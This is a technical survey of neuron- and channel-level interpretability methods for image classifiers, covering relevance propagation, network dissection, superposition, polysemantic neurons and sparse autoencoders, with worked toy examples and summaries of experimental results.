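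Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that computed the absolute values of six inputs. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two hidden neurons per input, or 12 in total. They trained versions with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons and switched on one input at a time. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, an input also sent both excitation and inhibition to the other outputs. These nearly cancelled, so the network still worked, but an attribution for one output would highlight an input that has no bearing on it.

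The same pattern also appears when the same inputs really do both raise and lower a neuron. Another set of networks computed "exclusive or", which should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, a hidden neuron for "at least one" excites the output and a hidden neuron for "both" inhibits it. This happened even in a network with enough hidden neurons to avoid superposition. In a small network, researchers can tell the two cases apart because they know which inputs should matter, but nobody knows this for a neuron in InceptionV1.

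Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence. If tension comes from interference, the same images should cause it in many neurons at once. They selected a set of images for each of 20 neurons in a layer and calculated

U = (number of different images selected) / (number of neurons × images per neuron)

U is 1 if no two neurons share an image, and 1/20 if all of them share the same set. It stayed close to 1 in every layer for the images with the highest activations, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for the images with the largest attributions. The images that ranked among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons had simple subjects, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle.

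Hamblin and colleagues took this as support for superposition, since each of these images seems to contain one prominent concept rather than many. Another explanation is that some images activate the preceding layer strongly overall. These images would produce large positive and negative products for almost any neuron with weights of both signs, whether or not the layer stores features in superposition. Under either explanation, strong opposition on an image of a dog's face may reveal little about the neuron being studied.

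### Measuring overlap against chance

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 0 for separate regions and 1 for identical ones. Unrelated regions also overlap to some extent. If each covers a random fraction p of the available area, the expected value is approximately

IoU ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

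For two random sets that each contain 10% of an image's pixels, this gives about 0.05. If both sets fall within the same quarter of the image, perhaps because a dog fills that quarter and the rest is sky, each set covers 40% of the available area and the expected value rises to 0.25. An overlap of 0.25 is therefore about five times the chance level for the whole image, but no more than chance within the dog.

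The regions that raise and lower a neuron must also both lie inside its receptive field, probably near the centre, which limits the area available to them. So a fair baseline has to use the same photograph and the same neuron position.

None of these studies measured how much the regions that raise and lower a hidden neuron overlap under LRP, compared with such a baseline. Bhati and colleagues mention an overlap in their castle example with VGG-16, but it is between regions of high relevance and regions of strong activation. They judged it by eye on one photograph, and neither heatmap shows what lowers a neuron. Gibaru and Nyiri compared two classes' maps but ignored signs, so a pixel that raises one class and lowers the other can count as agreement.

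In a fairly simple controlled test, researchers could take many neurons at the same position in one layer, calculate how much each pixel raises and lowers each neuron, and select the top 10% of pixels by each total. They could then compare the overlap between a neuron's own raising and lowering regions with the overlap between one neuron's raising region and another's lowering region. Similar overlap in both cases would suggest that it comes from something the neurons share, such as the photograph or the averaging in the layers below. Clearly greater overlap within single neurons would be evidence that each neuron's opposed inputs concentrate in the same place.

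## Which neurons carry a given part of the image

The best evidence that relevance propagation can distinguish hidden units comes from methods that trace a class score back through one channel at a time. These methods produce visibly different maps for different channels, even in networks where the maps of single neurons are nearly identical.

### Following one channel

Achtibat and colleagues call their method concept relevance propagation (CRP). The analyst runs LRP backward from a class score, such as "dog", and pauses at a chosen hidden layer, where every neuron now has a relevance for that class. The analyst keeps the relevance of one channel at all its positions, sets the relevance of the other channels to zero, and continues down to the pixels. With the signed rule, the step below the chosen layer becomes

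Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 for neurons in the kept channel and 0 for all others. The same mask works with the other LRP rules, and it can keep several channels at once.

Suppose the two-pixel network had a class score s = 2h₁ + h₂. With both pixels at 1, the score is 9, of which h₁ contributes 6 and h₂ contributes 3. Keeping only h₁ gives the map (4, 2), and keeping only h₂ gives (1, 2). The two maps add up to (5, 4), the ordinary map of s.

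For a single neuron, the mask doesn't make the map more distinctive. The map of h₁, started from its own activation, was (2, 1), and its CRP map is double that. But a channel contains many neurons at different positions, and its CRP map adds up their maps, giving more weight to neurons that matter more to the class. Two channels can therefore get different CRP maps because their neurons have different maps or because the channels matter to the class at different positions.

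A CRP map still shows only where the evidence is, so Achtibat and colleagues pair it with example images. They collect the images on which a channel's relevance to a chosen class is highest, rather than those on which its activation is highest, as is usual. They then crop these images to the parts that the CRP map highlights. For one channel of VGG-16 and the class "dog", the crops showed fur. Because relevance depends on the class, one channel can have a different set of examples for each class.

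### What the channels seemed to detect

An ordinary relevance map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted mostly the bird's head. CRP divided the evidence among several channels: "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, "dots" on the torso, and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect their own reading of the example images.

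Another photograph showed a safe with a watermark across it. Achtibat and colleagues selected the watermark in the relevance map and looked up which channels of a VGG-16 had contributed most there. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images in which they were most relevant suggested written characters. The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another. The network's confidence changed but it still recognised the safe, so the watermark had contributed to the prediction without determining it.

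One of these channels also had high relevance on photographs of whistles, mops and can openers with similar watermarks. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs. Watermarks, whiskers and webs all contain thin pale lines, so "watermark channel" would have been too narrow a label, even though it fitted the photograph of the safe.

The clearest separation was among four channels that all responded to buttons. On a photograph of a remote control, their activations partly overlapped. For the class "remote control", two channels associated with round buttons received mostly positive relevance, a channel associated with computer keys received negative relevance, and the fourth received none. For the class "laptop" on a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. CRP can thus distinguish channels that respond in the same place. In this example, though, the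 distinction comes from the layers above them, which determine whether a channel counts for or against a class, so the channels' own maps don't need to differ.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use these explanations. They trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They recruited participants online, showed each group of 25 explanations from one of five methods, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. Participants who saw CRP explanations correctly identified 89.1% of the cases in which the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% of those in which it had not. For the next best method, Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a convolutional layer, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. For Integrated Gradients they were 53.7% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing, yet those participants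 reported the highest confidence.

The CRP group saw example images as well as maps, and the other groups saw only maps, so the study can't separate the benefit of following channels from the benefit of having examples. Participants also knew which artefact to look for, whereas an analyst studying an unlabelled channel doesn't know what feature to expect. The study did not test whether people could name a channel's feature correctly.

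CRP is still used. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* applies the same masking to a genomics network to find which DNA bases contribute to a cell type's score through a given unit.

### From a region to its channels

An analyst may want to go the other way, from a region such as the dog's head to the channels that carry its evidence. The calculation for s already contains the answer:

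| | Pixel x₁ | Pixel x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Each row is a CRP map. Each column divides one pixel's relevance among the hidden neurons. For example, four of the five units of relevance at x₁ passed through h₁. The totals on the right are the hidden neurons' ordinary relevances, and the totals at the bottom form the ordinary relevance map. In a real network, a row would usually stand for a channel and a column for a region of many pixels.

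Gibaru and Nyiri write the entry for neuron v and region M as

μᵥ(M) = μᵥ · Rᵥ(M)

where μᵥ is the neuron's relevance to the class and Rᵥ(M) is the fraction of the neuron's own relevance map that lies in M. They compute that fraction for all neurons in one forward pass. Pixels in the region start at 1 and all others at 0, and each neuron then takes a weighted average of the values below it, using the LRP shares as weights. For the region x₁, this gives 2/3 at h₁ and 1/3 at h₂, and multiplying by the relevances 6 and 3 gives 4 and 1, as in the table.

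Before 2026, Achtibat and colleagues had already read relevance by region to find the watermark channels and to draw "concept atlases", which mark each patch of an image with its most relevant channel. In the woodpecker's atlas, the "red spot" channel was also the second most relevant in the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe. Gibaru and Nyiri then proved that the entries add up correctly in both directions and measured them on a large set of photographs.

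The entries can be read as shares only if the rule never produces negative relevance. For the earlier neuron n = 2h₁ − h₂, the second pixel's column would contain 2 and −2 under the signed rule, so the pixel's evidence can't be meaningfully divided into percentages carried by h₁ and h₂.

### The heads and bodies of 200 pets

Gibaru and Nyiri used VGG-16 and photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which includes an outline of each animal and a box around its head. They divided each photograph into head, body and background. They examined 581 photographs and kept 200 (63 of cats and 137 of dogs). They excluded the rest, mostly because cropping cut off part of the head or because the head or body was too small.

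They tested the positive rule and a rule in which more active neurons send a larger share of their relevance to the inputs that raised them. Neither rule produces negative relevance on this network. The medians over the 200 photographs were:

| | Positive rule | Activity-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head's share of the pixel relevance | 51% | 46% |
| Relevance per unit of area, head relative to body | 2.5 | 2.1 |
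| Channels that carry half of the head's evidence, last convolutional layer | 24 of 512 | 31 of 512 |
| The same, tenth convolutional layer | 65 of 512 | 87 of 512 |
| Share of their evidence that the head's ten leading channels draw from the head | 76% | 73% |
| Channels among the ten leading ones for both head and body | 3 | 2 |

The head covered 21% of the image in the median photograph. Under the positive rule, the head received more relevance per unit area than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs.

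The figure of 24 channels does not by itself show selectivity, because a small number of channels might also carry half of the evidence for the whole image, and Gibaru and Nyiri did not report that count. The last two rows are more informative. If all channels had the same map, the head's ten leading channels would draw 51% of their evidence from the head under the positive rule, the same as the image as a whole. The channels would also rank in the same order for head and body, so the two lists of ten would be identical. Instead, the head's leading channels drew 76% of their evidence from the head, and the two lists shared three channels. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 512 channels would share 0.2 on average, so the head and the body share more leading channels than expected by chance, but far from all.

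Choosing the channels that carry most of the head's evidence favours channels with a high share in the head, which must account for some of the gap between 51% and 76%. It can't account for the whole gap, because identical maps would give 51% for every choice of channels, so the channels' maps must differ even under the positive rule.

### How this fits with near-identical maps

This result seems to contradict the near-identical maps of the eight toyshop neurons, which also came from VGG-16 and the positive rule. It also seems to contradict Gibaru and Nyiri's own finding that the maps of an image's top two classes are nearly the same.

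The class result is easier to explain because a class map mixes the maps of many channels. In the two-pixel network, h₁ sends 67% of its relevance to the first pixel and h₂ sends 33%. The score s = 2h₁ + h₂ sends 56% of its relevance there, and a second score, 3h₁ + 2h₂, would send 53%. The two scores therefore have similar maps even though the maps of h₁ and h₂ differ.

Position is the likely explanation for the hidden neurons. No experiment has tested this directly, but it follows from the network's architecture. The neurons of a convolutional channel have receptive fields centred on different parts of the photograph, and pixels near the centre of a field have the most influence on its neuron, so relevance that starts at a position over the head will tend to stay near the head. The eight toyshop neurons were in a fully connected layer, where each neuron takes input from every position,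 so their relevance had spread across the whole photograph before it entered the convolutional layers.

Depth probably matters less here. Relevance from the toyshop neurons passed through one fully connected layer and thirteen convolutional layers, and relevance from the last convolutional layer passes through the same thirteen. Relevance from the tenth convolutional layer passes through only ten, so its neurons' maps should stay more distinct, but the pet experiment includes only channel counts for that layer.

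Position alone could produce separation as strong as that in the pet experiment. Suppose all the neurons at one position, over the head, have exactly the same map, with 80% of the relevance in the head. Suppose all the neurons at a second position, over the body, also share a map, with 20% in the head. A channel with nine tenths of its relevance at the first position and one tenth at the second draws

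0.9 · 80% + 0.1 · 20% = 74%

of its evidence from the head. A channel with the opposite distribution draws 26%. The two channels look well separated even though no neuron's map differs from those of its neighbours at the same position. This would agree with the convergence that Sixt and colleagues measured among channels at the same position.

The pet experiment therefore can't show whether LRP would distinguish a collar neuron from a fur neuron at the same spot on the dog's neck. Researchers could check by replacing every neuron's map with the average map at its position and recalculating the 76% figure. If it barely changed, the separation would come from position. A simpler baseline would be to enlarge each channel's 14 × 14 grid of activations to the size of the photograph and measure how much of the activation falls on the head, without any relevance propagation below that layer.

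Even if the channels' maps did differ at the same position, they would link a channel only to a region, such as the head, and not to a visual feature. A channel whose evidence comes mostly from the head could be responding to eyes, ears, fur or an outline.

The shares also depend on the rule. Switching to the activity-weighted rule raised the number of channels that carry half of the head's evidence from 24 to 31, and a rule with negative relevance could change the shares much more. Gibaru and Nyiri state that the shares describe how relevance flows under the chosen rule and do not test the units' causal effects. Removing the 24 channels might therefore have a smaller or larger effect than their share suggests.

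### Objects on a game screen

In their study of game-playing agents, Beylier and colleagues combined neurons and regions in a similar way, with the objects on the screen as the regions. For each object o, they averaged over N game images, usually 50:

h(o) = (1/N) · Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₖ(o, x)

Here Rₖ(x) is neuron k's relevance to the agent's output on image x, and Rₖ(o, x) is the part of that neuron's map that falls on the object. Each product is one entry in a table like the one above, and the inner sum adds up a column. If each neuron's map adds up to 1 and the sum includes every neuron, the result is the relevance that ordinary LRP would assign to the object. The separate neuron maps therefore make no difference to the profile, apart from the small part of the relevance carried by neurons left out of the sum.

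The profiles can still usefully summarise where relevance goes. Beylier and colleagues compared four training algorithms on four Atari games and followed the profiles during training. They repeated their main results with gradients and with a method that alters the input, which guards against artefacts peculiar to LRP. They also warned that the profiles alone can't establish whether an agent uses an object, so in *Breakout*, for instance, they changed the colours of the bricks and other parts of the screen to see which agents played worse. They had reason to be careful, because an earlier review by Atrey and colleagues had found experimental checks for only 7% of interpretability claims.

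### Whole vectors instead of single neurons

CRP and the region table both use single channels, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a simplification. They expect networks to generally encode a concept in a set of channels. An analyst can keep such a set in the mask if someone has identified it.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, argue that the single neuron is the wrong unit for attribution, because single neurons are often polysemantic and, under superposition, a feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons. They instead use the list of all activations at one position of a layer, which they call a pointwise feature vector. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each vector has 512 entries.

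To divide such a vector among the positions below it, they first calculate the part v̂ᵢ that each lower position i contributes to the vector v. The position's share, or sharing ratio, is

μᵢ = (v̂ᵢ · v) / ‖v‖²

Suppose a vector (3, 4) is the sum of a contribution (4, 4) from one position and (−1, 0) from another. The first position's share is (12 + 16)/25 = 1.12 and the second's is −3/25 = −0.12, which is negative because its contribution points away from the vector. The shares add up to 1. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives one map for the whole vector.

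All 512 neurons at a position then share one map. This loses little information if their separate maps are nearly identical under the positive rule, but an analyst can't use the shared map to tell whether a particular neuron responds to collars.

Kim and colleagues compared their class maps with those of other methods on 752 ImageNet photographs. In the pointing game at full image resolution, their method scored 0.925 on VGG-16 and the positive rule scored 0.855. The gap was much larger on ResNet-50, where their method scored 0.953 and the positive rule scored 0.543. On a measure of faithfulness, the positive rule did better than their method on VGG-16 (0.098 against 0.069) but worse on ResNet-50 (0.012 against 0.082).

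These scores do not show that vectors make better units than neurons. To make the maps specific to a class, Kim and colleagues weight the positions in the last layer with a score based on Grad-CAM and subtract the average over all classes. Some of the advantage could come from this step, which resembles the subtraction in contrastive LRP. The tests also compare only class maps, not maps of individual vectors.

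A vector also mixes many features, so Kim and colleagues looked for directions within it that recur across images. One tool they used was a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. They applied it to CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, and used a version of LRP adapted to transformers to find which image patches contributed to each direction's activation. To test the attributions, they added patches to a blank image, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the activation returned. It generally returned faster when they ranked the patches by attribution than by the direction's activation at each patch.

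In a transformer, a neuron's position is a much weaker guide to which part of the image it carries information about than in VGG-16, because the network mixes information from distant parts of the image in its early layers. In one photograph, a direction that Kim and colleagues labelled "despair" was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, while the attribution highlighted spilled pills elsewhere.

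## What a neuron responds to across many images

An analyst can use a relevance map to find a neuron's feature only if the neuron has one. Whether it does depends on how the neuron responds across many images, which researchers have mostly studied without relevance maps. They usually score whole channels, which is appropriate because the neurons in a channel respond to the same patterns in different parts of the image.

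### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Some of the best evidence that single channels respond to recognisable features comes from a method called network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (*Network Dissection*, 2017) used to compare each channel of several image classifiers with 1,197 labelled concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark individual pixels, so they show where in a photograph a dog is, for example.

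For each channel k, the method finds the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the image collection. It enlarges the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image x and marks the area above the threshold, Mₖ(x). The labels for a concept c mark another area, L_c(x). The score is the intersection over union of the two areas, added up over the whole collection:

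IoU = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

A channel counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose that dogs cover 1% of the total area and the channel's marked area covers 0.5%. The channel passes once about 12% of its marked area falls on dogs. Only 1% would fall there by chance, so the match would be informative, but the other 88% of the channel's strongest activity could be on anything. A reliable channel can also score low. For example, one that responds only to dogs' noses can't cover a whole dog.

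Bau and colleagues therefore asked human raters to check the labels, using AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For 194 of the 256 channels (76%) in its last convolutional layer, raters accepted a description that another person had written after looking at the channel's top image patches. These channels had a recognisable theme, and raters accepted 71% of their automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. People therefore agreed with the automatic label for a little over half of all 256 channels. In the first layer, raters accepted descriptions for 57 of 96 channels and only 37% of the automatic labels for those 57. Raters judged only the patches on which each channel was most active.

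In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel detected airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". Its overlap score was 0.09, but a simple threshold on its highest activation distinguished new photographs of ImageNet's two airplane classes from those of the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

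Balanced accuracy gives planes and non-planes equal weight, although planes make up only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the channel had the same error rate on both, about 99% of the images above the threshold would show something other than a plane. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more planes. The channel is a useful airplane detector, but inferring that an image contains a plane just because the neuron is active would be unreliable.

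### Are the channels special?

Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures of channels were as easy to interpret as the channels themselves. If so, there would be little reason to study single neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing the 256 activations at each position with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation recovers the original activations.

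A rotation of two channels shows what changes. Suppose that one channel is 1 for dogs and the other is 1 for sky. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new channels are

(dog + sky) / √2  and  (sky − dog) / √2

The first new channel is about 0.71 for both a dog and sky, so it can't separate them alone, but the two new channels together still can.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated AlexNet's channels. A full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, so the original channels matched human concepts much better than random mixtures of them did. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, and the number fell in both.

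But a network doesn't need this alignment to classify well. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Training with batch normalisation, which rescales activations, also produced a network with far fewer detectors and slightly higher accuracy. So although training can produce single-feature channels, an analyst can't assume that a good classifier has them.

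Zhou and colleagues also noticed that for some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a random mixture in the rotated layer looked highly consistent. But the overlap score, which covers the whole collection, showed that the mixture was a worse detector than the original channel. The top images alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Combinations of channels

Random mixtures are an easy opponent. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single channels with mixtures chosen for a particular concept. For each concept, they trained a set of weights wₖ, one per channel, to predict which pixels belong to it:

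M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

The bracket is 1 where channel k is above its threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere. The S-shaped function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and pixels above ½ count as part of the concept. Using a single channel is the same as setting all the other weights to zero, so the best combination can't do worse than a single channel on the training images. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compared single channels with combinations on separate images.

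In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a combination of channels marked a concept's pixels at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of 682 concepts. On the easier task of deciding whether an image contained the concept, it did at least as well for 88.1%. Even for simple concepts such as colours, combinations sometimes scored up to four times as high as single channels. Pixel marking was best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most of the concepts on which combinations did worse had very few example images or covered tiny areas.

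This is compatible with the rotation result. If the evidence for "dog" is concentrated in 16 channels, any one of them can be a much better dog detector than a random mixture of 256 channels and still be worse than the 16 together. Fong and Vedaldi also found that channels that scored well individually tended to get large weights in the combination. A successful combination shows that the layer contains the information, but later layers might use it in some other way.

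The same channel was often the best match for several concepts. One was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. This is weak evidence that the channel represents several features, because "torso of a farm animal" is a reasonable single feature that had no label. Some sharing was also inevitable, since the test assigned 682 concepts to a layer with 256 channels.

### Three features in two neurons

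The harder case is a polysemantic neuron, which responds to unrelated features. Deciding whether features are unrelated can be difficult. In *Network Dissection*, one GoogLeNet channel responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Horses and dogs are both animals, and a jet's body is roughly a pale ellipsoid, so either channel might respond to a single feature that is hard to describe.

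Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, could explain why polysemantic neurons exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares such a network to a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept. If there are many more features than neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes this argument for language models.

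Two neurons, p and q, can store three features like this:

| Feature in the image | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Collar | 1 | 0 |
| Maze | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three:

collar = ReLU(p − q)

maze = ReLU(q − p)

wheel = ReLU(p + q − 1)

For a wheel, the three results are 0, 0 and 1, as they should be. The scheme fails when a collar and a maze appear together, because p and q are then both 1 and the next layer detects a wheel that isn't there. But photographs of dogs in mazes are rare, so the network gains a third feature and makes only an occasional mistake.

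Neuron p responds to collars and wheels, and neuron q responds to mazes and wheels. Neither neuron corresponds to just one feature, but the network reliably distinguishes all three. An analyst could clearly identify the combination of p and q that detects wheels.

It is less certain how much of this happens in real image classifiers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small artificial networks and reported that superposition gave them a mix of polysemantic and single-feature neurons, much like the mix in InceptionV1, where the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. The paper describes superposition as likely to occur in real networks, but other results as much less certain to carry over, such as the geometric patterns that features formed in the toy models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of only some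 polysemantic neurons.

### A correct region with a misleading label

Suppose an LRP method worked perfectly on neuron p. On the photograph of the dog, p has an activation of 1, and the map correctly assigns all of it to the collar. An analyst who concludes that p is a collar neuron will predict that it is inactive on a photograph of a bicycle, but its activation there is also 1. A correct map of the bicycle would highlight the wheels.

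This mistake comes from generalising from one photograph to all photographs, so a more accurate attribution rule can't fix it. The analyst could discover the second feature by making maps for a varied set of images on which p is active. Even then, most of the discovery would come from the choice of images, because finding p active on a bicycle is enough to refute the label. The map would only add that the wheels are responsible.

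This problem also differs from the one with Hamblin and colleagues' curve detector, whose value rose for one kind of curve and fell for another. Collars and wheels both raise p, so keeping the signs of the contributions wouldn't separate them.

If the pattern in InceptionV1 holds for other convolutional networks, polysemantic neurons are most common in late layers, where the positive rule also has the most steps over which to erase the differences between neurons' maps. An analyst who studies a late neuron may therefore find that its map barely differs from other neurons' maps and that the neuron itself responds to several unrelated features.

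### Predicting activations from example images

Analysts usually look for a neuron's feature by collecting the images on which it is most and least active. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from these images. They showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the channel strongly.

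In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time. Participants who saw no example images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When feature visualizations replaced the photographs, participants were right 82% of the time. Feature visualizations are synthetic images made by adjusting pixels step by step to raise a channel's activation. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people.

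*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation in terms of this kind of test:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By that measure, the photographs had a utility of about 0.42 and the synthetic images about 0.32.

The result for a single example applies more directly to LRP, because a relevance map also describes a neuron's behaviour on one image. When participants saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones, they were right 73% of the time. The experiment did not include relevance maps, which might raise this figure by showing which part of the photograph mattered, or lower it by drawing attention to the wrong part.

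A high score also doesn't show that a channel responds to only one feature. If the nine examples for neuron p included collars and wheels, a participant could match a new wheel to the old ones without finding a common theme. Borowski and colleagues looked at the channels and were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly. The difficult channels tended to have varied examples, or examples with more than one possible common theme.

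Borowski and colleagues made the test easy because they wanted an upper limit on how helpful the images could be. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a much larger version online, with 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. Participants who saw photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every network. Feature visualizations were less helpful for every network the study tested them on.

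For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder. They kept the same example images but drew the new photographs from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs. Accuracy still fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes did not reliably stay predictable.

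Some drop is expected, because less extreme photographs probably contain weaker versions of the feature. Zimmermann and colleagues considered another innocent explanation, that the most extreme photographs might form a separate group that behaves differently. They found no sign of a separate peak in the distribution of activations, which tapered off smoothly. But a smooth distribution can still come from several features if they produce activations of similar size. Neuron p, for example, would have a single peak at 1 containing activations from both collars and wheels.

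Fong and Vedaldi found a related problem in AlexNet. On many images that contained a concept, the best single channel for that concept never reached its threshold, so the area it marked didn't overlap the concept. They recommended showing examples from every tenth of the range of scores instead of only the highest-scoring ones. For single channels, the marked areas became hard to interpret except near the top of the range.

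The study of nine networks also bears on superposition. A larger network has more neurons, so it might give more features a neuron of their own, which would make its neurons easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such improvement. The newest designs they tested, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. This doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis, because a larger network may also learn more features and so have just as many per neuron.

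This result does not contradict *Network Dissection*, which ranked ResNet above VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. That ranking counted how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer, and a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues found that VGG had detectors for the most concepts relative to its number of channels. A network can therefore cover more concepts without its average neuron being any easier to understand.

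### Examples that depend on their source

The top images for a neuron also depend on which collection the analyst searches. Neuron p would look like a pure collar neuron in a collection of pet photographs and a pure wheel neuron in a collection of street scenes. Each description would fit all the examples from its collection but would be incomplete.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in the final layer of the language model BERT. They saw what looked like a consistent pattern, but it could change when the sentences came from another collection. They attributed this illusion partly to how BERT arranges its internal representations and partly to common text collections covering only a narrow part of possible English. They advised researchers to use several datasets.

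The experiment used sentences, so it doesn't show how common the illusion is in image classifiers, but the reasoning about narrow collections also applies to photographs. Most of the studies here used ImageNet, whose photographs typically have one prominent subject from a fixed list of categories. A neuron's response to anything outside that list would rarely appear among the examples.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated that feature visualization can also mislead, even though it seems to avoid this dependence by not searching a collection of images. The procedure passes through synthetic images that look unlike photographs, so its result can depend on behaviour that photographs never trigger. Someone could exploit this by adding neurons that are active only on synthetic images, making a channel's visualization show an arbitrary picture without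 changing the channel's response to ordinary photographs.

Real photographs are safer in this respect, because a photograph that strongly activates a neuron is direct evidence of the neuron's behaviour. But it is risky to assume that the neuron responds only to the feature that stands out in a few such photographs.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

One response to polysemantic neurons is to keep each neuron but sort its activations. *PURE* (2024) sorts them by which lower-layer neurons contributed to each one. It assumes that each of a neuron's features has its own circuit, meaning its own set of contributing lower-layer neurons.

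The method collects the images on which a neuron is most active. For each image, it attributes the neuron's activation backward to a lower layer, which gives a list of how much each neuron in that layer contributed. It then groups these lists with k-means, which divides points into k clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its cluster. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron. In the paper's main example, this splits one neuron into two virtual neurons, one for "hairy dog" and one for "maze".

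Neuron p might have four top images, with these contributions from two lower neurons, one for dark bands and one for spokes:

| Image | Dark bands | Spokes |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel with collar | 5 | 0 |
| Terrier with collar | 4 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 5 |
| Cart | 1 | 4 |

With k = 2, the dogs form one cluster and the vehicles the other, and the method requires no definition of a collar or a wheel to separate them.

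*PURE* treats the attributed contributions as a fingerprint of how the neuron became active on each image, then compares the fingerprints to find the neuron's features. Because the backward pass stops early, it also avoids much of the repeated averaging that makes pixel maps alike. The four fingerprints make it fairly obvious that p has another feature, which an analyst couldn't tell from the relevance map of a dog's collar.

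K-means returns however many clusters the analyst asks for, so it would split the top images even for a neuron that responds to a single feature, perhaps into collars seen from the left and from the right. A feature that never produces one of the top activations won't appear in any cluster. And if two features reach the neuron through the same lower neurons, their fingerprints will match and clustering won't separate them. This could easily happen under superposition, because the lower neurons may be polysemantic too.

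### Learning new units

Sparse autoencoders, one of the tools that Kim and colleagues used, drop the assumption that the neuron is the right unit. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations at one position, a vector a, and computes a longer list of new activations f. It then tries to rebuild the original vector from the new list:

f = ReLU(W·a + b)  and  â = D·f

Each column of D is a direction in the space of the old neurons, and the corresponding entry of f is how strongly that direction is present. In a common version, training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

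‖a − â‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activity in the new units, so that only a few are active at once. The columns of D have a fixed length, usually 1, because training could otherwise make the second term arbitrarily small by lengthening them.

A wheel produces the vector (1, 1) on neurons p and q. An autoencoder could rebuild this from a collar unit with direction (1, 0) and a maze unit with direction (0, 1), at a total activity of 2. A dedicated wheel unit with direction (0.71, 0.71) would need an activity of 1.41, so training should favour having one if wheels are common enough. Collars, mazes and wheels would then each have their own unit, although no neuron in the network corresponds to wheels alone.

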